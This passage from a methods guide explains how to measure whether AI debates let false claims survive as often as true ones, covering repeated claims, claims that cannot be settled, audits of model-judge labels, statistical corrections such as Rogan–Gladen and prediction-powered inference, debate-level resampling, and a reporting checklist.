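Researchers should therefore record how often each claim is mentioned and when. Mentions before the opponent's first reply are the most useful, because the reply can't have caused them. A stronger test is to run two versions of a debate that differ only in whether a debater states a claim once or three times. This should be done with both true and false claims.

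### How often debaters repeat themselves

Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, measured repetition in eight-turn policy debates among four models, covering 71 topics in six languages. A model split each turn into at most four arguments, each with a main claim. A program then compared each claim with all those from earlier turns:

repetition score of a turn = average over its claims c of the largest sim(c, p)

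where p is any claim from an earlier turn and sim measures similarity in meaning. Suppose a turn has two claims, and their closest earlier matches score 0.9 and 0.5. The turn's score is 0.7. Scores tend to rise during a debate partly because later claims have more earlier ones to match, so Lai also checked the results with a fixed number of earlier claims.

The average similarity score was 0.66 in English and 0.71 in Chinese, the only language that scored higher than English with all three similarity programs. Human annotators read 200 pairs of earlier and later claims from the English and Chinese debates. After weighting the sample to represent all the pairs, Lai estimated that the later claim repeated the substance of the earlier one in about 21% of the English pairs and 17% of the Chinese ones. Including partial repetition and extensions raised both figures to about 55%. Repetition is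 common enough that it matters whether a comparison counts each claim once or counts every mention.

The human labels gave no evidence that Chinese debates were more repetitive, and the automatic score correlated weakly with the labels for individual pairs (0.195). In a sample from the most similar tenth of pairs, a model classified only 28.5% as redundant restatements, while 35.0% were classified as rebuttals and 36.5% as refinements or extensions.

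A debate study that merged claims by similarity alone could put "Repairs cost £3 million" and "Repairs did not cost £3 million" in the same row, although one is false and the other true. Similarity scores can be used to find pairs to check, but someone still has to read them before merging.

Instructions also change how much debaters repeat. Asking for at least one new argument, example or the like in each turn lowered the repetition score in all six languages. If two debate formats use different instructions, a comparison that counts mentions may reflect those instructions rather than how well the formats filter out falsehoods. The policy debates had no truth labels, so they can't show whether models repeat false claims more than true ones.

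### Dropping undecidable claims

Leaving undecidable claims out of D is safer than calling them false, but it can still create a difference. If truth has no effect on survival and the reference leaves a fifth of the claims undecidable, the result depends on which claims are missing.

| Claims the reference can't settle | True claims left that survived | False claims left that survived | D, in points |
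|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 of 500 (50.0%) | 250 of 500 (50.0%) | 0 |
| 100 true ones that failed and 100 false ones that survived | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | +25 |
| 100 true ones that survived and 100 false ones that failed | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | −25 |

The case in the second row of the table could easily arise in debates about a closed text. If the opponent and the annotator use the same text, a false claim that the text doesn't contradict is hard to refute and also has no truth label. It survives the debate, but the study excludes it. True claims that the text doesn't support may fail because the judge wants evidence, and the study excludes those too. As a result, it overstates how well debate works.

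The third row could arise if debaters have a fuller source than the annotator does, such as the inspection report in the earlier bridge example, and judges also ignore false claims that are too vague for the reference to contradict.

An incomplete reference distorts the comparison when the missing claims have a different survival rate from the rest and that difference isn't the same for true and false claims. In this example, D would stay at zero even if the reference missed more false claims than true ones, as long as it was equally likely to miss survivors and failures within each group.

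Comparing the survival rates of undecidable claims and other claims won't reveal the distortion, because in both distorted cases half of the undecidable claims survived, the same share as in the rest of the data.

Another tempting check is to label all the undecidable claims true, then all of them false. For the second row, both give a D of +20.8 points, so the result looks stable although the correct answer is zero. To find the real limits, researchers have to treat survivors and failures differently:

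- Lowest D: label undecidable survivors false and undecidable failures true.
- Highest D: label undecidable survivors true and undecidable failures false.

In the second row, the value ranges from 0 (250 of 500 minus 250 of 500) to +40 points (350 of 500 minus 150 of 500). In the third row, it ranges from −40 to 0 points. The correct value is at one end of each range.

In the one-round bridge debate, labeling the single undecidable claim false gives a D of +0.25, and labeling it true gives −0.40. Researchers should report this range next to the main estimate, along with how many undecidable claims from each side survived and how many failed.

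## Auditing labels and correcting the estimate

Researchers can measure and adjust for the label errors they can't prevent. Experts check a random sample of the labels, and the researchers use the results to correct the estimate for all the claims. The correction depends on the quality of the experts' sample, so the study needs safeguards in place before the checking starts.

### Fixing the rules and hiding the outcome

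Before calculating D, researchers should specify the model and prompt that will do the labeling, as well as the reference and the main survival rule. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model settings in advance and reporting every combination tested, because readers can hardly tell afterwards whether someone chose a model for its result. In their tests, choosing the model and prompt selectively could hide 98.1% of real differences.

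Whoever labels a claim's truth should see the claim and the reference, but not the speaker, the speaker's side, the verdict or later turns. This applies to models too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements while varying the stated source. All four agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese people.

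Some claims need more context. "Debater B said that the flood closed the bridge" can only be checked against the transcript, so the labeler has to see B's turn. Labelers can sometimes tell which side a claim helps from the claim alone. Anyone who knows the bridge question can tell that "The bridge closed three months before the flood" helps A. Researchers can make the side harder to notice by mixing claims from many debates in random order. They can also ask labelers to guess each claim's side, then check whether the guesses beat chance.

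A different person or model should code survival, without seeing the truth labels or the reference. The experts who audit the labels shouldn't see the labels they are checking. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labeling form showed people the model judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls them toward it. In a debate study, this bias would make the labeler look more accurate than it is, and the correction would be too small.

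### Drawing the audit sample

The experts should check a random sample from every combination of truth label, survival and side. With two labels, that makes eight groups, or twelve if "undecidable" counts as a third. A simple random sample might contain very few surviving false claims from the honest side, for example, and researchers need to know how the labeler treats them. If a group is very small, the experts can check all of it.

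Groups of different sizes need different weights. In the earlier example where label errors created a link, half of 1,000 claims survived and 70% were true in both halves, but the labeler marked too many survivors true and too many of the rest false. If we ignore debate side for simplicity, perfect experts would find the following.

| Group | Claims | Share that experts find true |
|---|---|---|
| Survived, labeled true | 392.5 | 84.7% |
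| Survived, labeled false | 107.5 | 16.3% |
| Did not survive, labeled true | 295 | 94.9% |
| Did not survive, labeled false | 205 | 34.1% |

Suppose the experts check 50 claims from each group. Among the 100 survivors they check, about 50 are true, and the labeler marked 42 of those as true. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 85%, but the actual figures are 95% and 60%. They differ because the experts checked nearly half of the survivors labeled false but only an eighth of those labeled true.

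To fix this, researchers multiply each group's audited share of true claims by the group's size and add the results. Among survivors, 84.7% of 392.5 plus 16.3% of 107.5 gives the correct total of 350 true claims out of 500. The same method works with three labels, since the experts can also estimate how many claims in each group are undecidable.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Researchers sometimes know a labeler's error rates but have no audit of the claims they want to correct. Rogan and Gladen published a formula for this situation in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways a claim can end up labeled true:

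observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The observed share is the share of claims labeled true, and the true share is the share that really are. Solving for the latter gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator measures how much better than chance the labeler is. If it is zero, true and false claims are equally likely to be labeled true, and the labels contain no information about the share of claims that are true.

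In the example, the labeler marked as true 78.5% of survivors and 59% of the other claims. Its sensitivity was 0.95 for survivors and 0.8 for the other claims, and its specificity was 0.6 for survivors and 0.9 for the others.

survivors: (0.785 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.385 ÷ 0.55 = 0.70

other claims: (0.59 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.49 ÷ 0.70 = 0.70

The true share is 70% in both groups, so 350 true claims survived and 350 did not. Half the false claims also survived, and D falls from 22.7 points to zero.

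The formula can also produce impossible answers. The corrected share is negative if the observed share is below 1 minus the specificity, and exceeds 1 if the observed share is above the sensitivity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three labels in one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge flagged no defects in a batch of AI agents' work where human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the observed share was zero, the formula could not give a corrected share above zero.

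*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. It measured sensitivity by counting types of defect, but the observed share by counting conversation turns. A debate study would make the same mistake if it measured sensitivity over every mention of a claim and then used that figure to correct a table with one row per distinct claim.

### Why one pooled error rate fails

The labeler's accuracy has to be estimated separately for survivors and for the rest, because the labeler is biased toward marking survivors true. Pooled rates treat that bias as a real difference between the claims. Over all 1,000 claims, the labeler has a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.75. Correcting with these figures gives a true share of 85.6% among survivors and 54.4% among the rest, and a D of about 37 points, the same wrong answer as assuming that the errors were random.

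Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports this problem in real data. The language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and other models judged their answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected labels put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers (sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09) but considerably better on Qwen's (0.38).

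A debate study faces the same problem, with surviving and failing claims in place of the two models. Fiedler recommends reporting this measure for each group, along with the difference between the groups and a confidence interval. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify pooling. On mathematics questions the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still put the wrong model clearly ahead when the two were almost tied.

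Correcting with separate error rates doesn't fully fix the estimate when the labeler is this poor. The biology estimate was close to zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. A model labels a large set of claims, and experts label a small random sample that the model also labels. The average gap between the model's labels and the experts' labels shows how far off the model is, and researchers subtract it:

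corrected share = model's share on the large set − average of (model's label − expert's label) on the sample

Labels count as 1 for true and 0 for false. In the example, an audit of survivors would show that the model overstates the share of true claims by 8.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 78.5 − 8.5 = 70%. For the other claims, the model understates the share by 11 points, so the corrected estimate is 59 + 11 = 70%.

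The method works however biased the model is, but it has two requirements. The audited claims must come from the same population as the claims being corrected, so researchers need a random sample from each survival group, or weights if they sampled some claims more heavily. The model must also be independent of the audited data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that using the same labels to train and correct a model makes its errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. Choosing the prompt that best matches the experts' audit labels would cause a similar problem, so researchers should test prompts in a separate pilot.

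Poor predictions can make the result less precise than the expert labels would be by themselves. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, to deal with this:

corrected share = experts' share on the sample + λ × (model's share on the large set − model's share on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the experts' labels. The data determine the value in between that gives the narrowest interval.

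Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples if the audit is random. For yes-or-no labels, its weighted version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that Rogan–Gladen stays accurate when the audited set and the main data have different shares of true items, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Suppose researchers had audited an earlier set of debates in which half of the claims were true, unlike in the current set. They could reuse the labeler's sensitivity and specificity if those hadn't changed, but not the average gap that prediction-powered inference uses. A new audit of randomly chosen claims from the current debates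 avoids this problem.

### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to samples where some claims are more likely to be audited than others. Its method, design-based supervised learning, suits audits that sample claims separately from each combination of label, survival and side. It requires only that researchers know each claim's chance of being audited and that this chance is never zero.

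Researchers first train a small statistical model on the expert labels to predict the probability that a claim is true. It can use the language model's label, survival, side and other features. Each claim then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R ÷ π) × (Y − g)

where g is the predicted probability, Y the expert's label, π the chance of being audited, and R is 1 if the experts checked the claim and 0 if they didn't.

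Suppose five false claims resemble A's claim that repairs cost £3 million, and each has a predicted probability of 0.9 of being true. Each has a one-in-five chance of being audited, and the experts audit one and find it false. The four unaudited claims keep their values of 0.9, which add up to 3.6. The audited claim gets 0.9 + 5 × (0 − 0.9) = −3.6. The total is zero, the correct number of true claims. The −3.6 is meaningful only as part of this total, because the one audited claim represents all five.

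The prediction for a claim must not use that claim's own expert label. Egami and colleagues therefore divide the data into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups. In a debate study, all the claims from one debate should stay in the same group.

The method was designed for labels that serve as the outcome in an analysis, but researchers can still use it for D. Adding up the corrected values among all survivors, and separately among all other claims, gives the estimated number of true claims in each group. Subtracting these from the group totals gives the estimated number of false claims, and D can be calculated from the four counts.

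Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, including one of 500 texts labeled for misinformation. The language model labeled these texts with 77.6% accuracy. When its labels were used directly, the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 points, and the 95% interval contained the right answer less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the right answer 96.2% of the time. Adding the model's 500 labels to the 100 expert labels reduced the typical error only slightly, from 5.0 points to 4.3.

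### What the correction costs in precision

Suppose the experts check another 200 claims from the same population as the 1,000, a random 100 that survived and a random 100 that didn't. The table gives the estimated difference in the share of true claims between survivors and the rest. The actual difference is zero. The margins come from the standard variance formulas and assume independent claims.

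| Method | Average estimate, in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 19.5 | ±6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one pooled error rate | 31.2 | ±11 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | ±18 |
| Expert labels alone | 0 | ±13 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±12 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ | 0 | ±10 |

The first row has the smallest margin and a wrong answer. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections are right on average but less precise than ignoring the model and using only the 200 expert labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a labeler has equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85% before Rogan–Gladen can be more precise than the expert labels alone, even with unlimited model labels. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.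 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how correcting an estimate can add uncertainty. Rapid HIV tests were positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. A debate study with few audited false claims would have the same weakness.

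Wider intervals also make real effects easier to miss. Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning and a similar method brought false positives down to the expected level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. False positives stayed at around 10% when researchers used only 100 human labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. For a small debate study, it might be best to have experts label everything.

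For larger studies, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas and software for calculating how many expert labels are needed to detect an effect of a given size. Treating the model's labels as expert labels in this calculation makes the sample too small.

### Resampling whole debates

Claims from one debate share a topic, two debaters and usually a judge, so they contain less information than the same number of independent claims. We can measure the loss with the same formula we used to show that nine similar judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. If each of 100 debates has ten claims and the correlation within a debate is 0.1, the 1,000 claims contain as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 526, independent claims. The margin of error for an average, such as the share of claims that are true, grows by about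 38%.

*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to television news, where a program identified the politicians on screen. The standard 95% intervals, which ignore clustering, contained the right answer less than 60% of the time, while a version that accounts for clusters could reach 95%. That version also allows experts to label only some of the items in a cluster, as they would in an audit of debates.

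Their formula assumes that every item in a cluster has the same chance of being labeled. An audit that favors certain labels or sides breaks this assumption, so resampling is easier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a recipe for a similar problem, in which a model classified pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers. Adapted to debates, it has four steps:

1. Draw debates at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
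2. Recalculate the observed shares and the labeler's error rates from the drawn debates, separately for survivors and other claims.
3. Apply the correction and calculate D.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The original recipe drew the error rates from a formula that treats the audited items as independent. Recalculating the rates from the drawn debates is safer, because the labeler may repeat a mistake within a debate. Either approach is better than treating the rates as exact, a practice that *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticizes in COVID-19 surveys. If several debates share a question, researchers should draw whole questions instead of individual debates.

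Clustering also affects how to spread the audit across debates. With the same correlation, 200 audited claims give about as much information as 182 independent ones if they come two each from 100 debates, but only about as much as 105 if they come ten each from 20 debates. The second plan may still take less expert time, since an expert who has read a long reference can check ten claims almost as easily as two.

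### When the experts may be wrong

All these corrections treat the experts' labels as correct. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be sensitive to mistakes in those labels, and a larger sample won't help if the experts keep making the same mistake.

Suppose the experts are also lenient and accept a tenth of the false claims that survived, perhaps because these are the most plausible ones. The corrected true share among survivors then rises from 70% to 73%, and D rises from zero to 3.7 points. If they accept a fifth, D is 7.6 points. A corrected D of 5 points would therefore be weak evidence, but one of 35 points would be much harder to explain by leniency.

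Researchers can do this systematically by also applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the experts' shares. They choose a plausible range for the experts' sensitivity and specificity, let the values differ between survivors and other claims, and report how D changes. Edwards and colleagues recommend excluding any combination of values that is inconsistent with the observed share. How often two experts disagree can help to set the range, but not its upper limit, because both experts may make the same mistakes.

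### What planted errors can estimate

Researchers know that the planted errors are false and the unaltered versions are true, so they can measure how often a labeler misses those errors or rejects the true versions. They can also include both kinds in the audit without telling the experts, which gives some evidence about the experts' own error rates.

These rates don't necessarily apply to the mistakes debaters make naturally. Edwards and colleagues state the general condition that sensitivity and specificity must carry over from the data used to measure them to the data being corrected. This condition may well fail here, because planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones.

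In the running example, the labeler catches only 60% of the natural false claims that survive. Suppose it catches 90% of the planted ones. A researcher who used 0.9 as the specificity for survivors would get a corrected true share of 81% instead of 70%. The correction would reduce D from 22.7 to 14.2 points, leaving more than half of the false link.

Planted claims also shouldn't go into the random audit sample used for prediction-powered inference. They don't represent what debaters say, because researchers chose how many of them would be false. Only an expert audit of natural claims can estimate the error rates for those claims.

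### A reporting checklist

Some of these items are adapted from Fiedler's checklist for model judges. A report on D should include:

- The rules fixed in advance, any later changes, and every labeling model and prompt tested.
- What the truth labelers, survival coders and auditing experts could see.
- The number of debates and distinct claims, and the size of each combination of label, survival and side.
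- How many claims the experts checked in each combination, and how they were selected.
- Sensitivity and specificity for survivors and for other claims, with intervals.
- D before correction, after correction, and from the expert labels alone.
- D within each side as well as overall.
- Confidence intervals from resampling whole debates.
- How D changes with different treatments of undecidable claims and different assumptions about expert error.
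- Results for planted errors, reported separately from natural ones.
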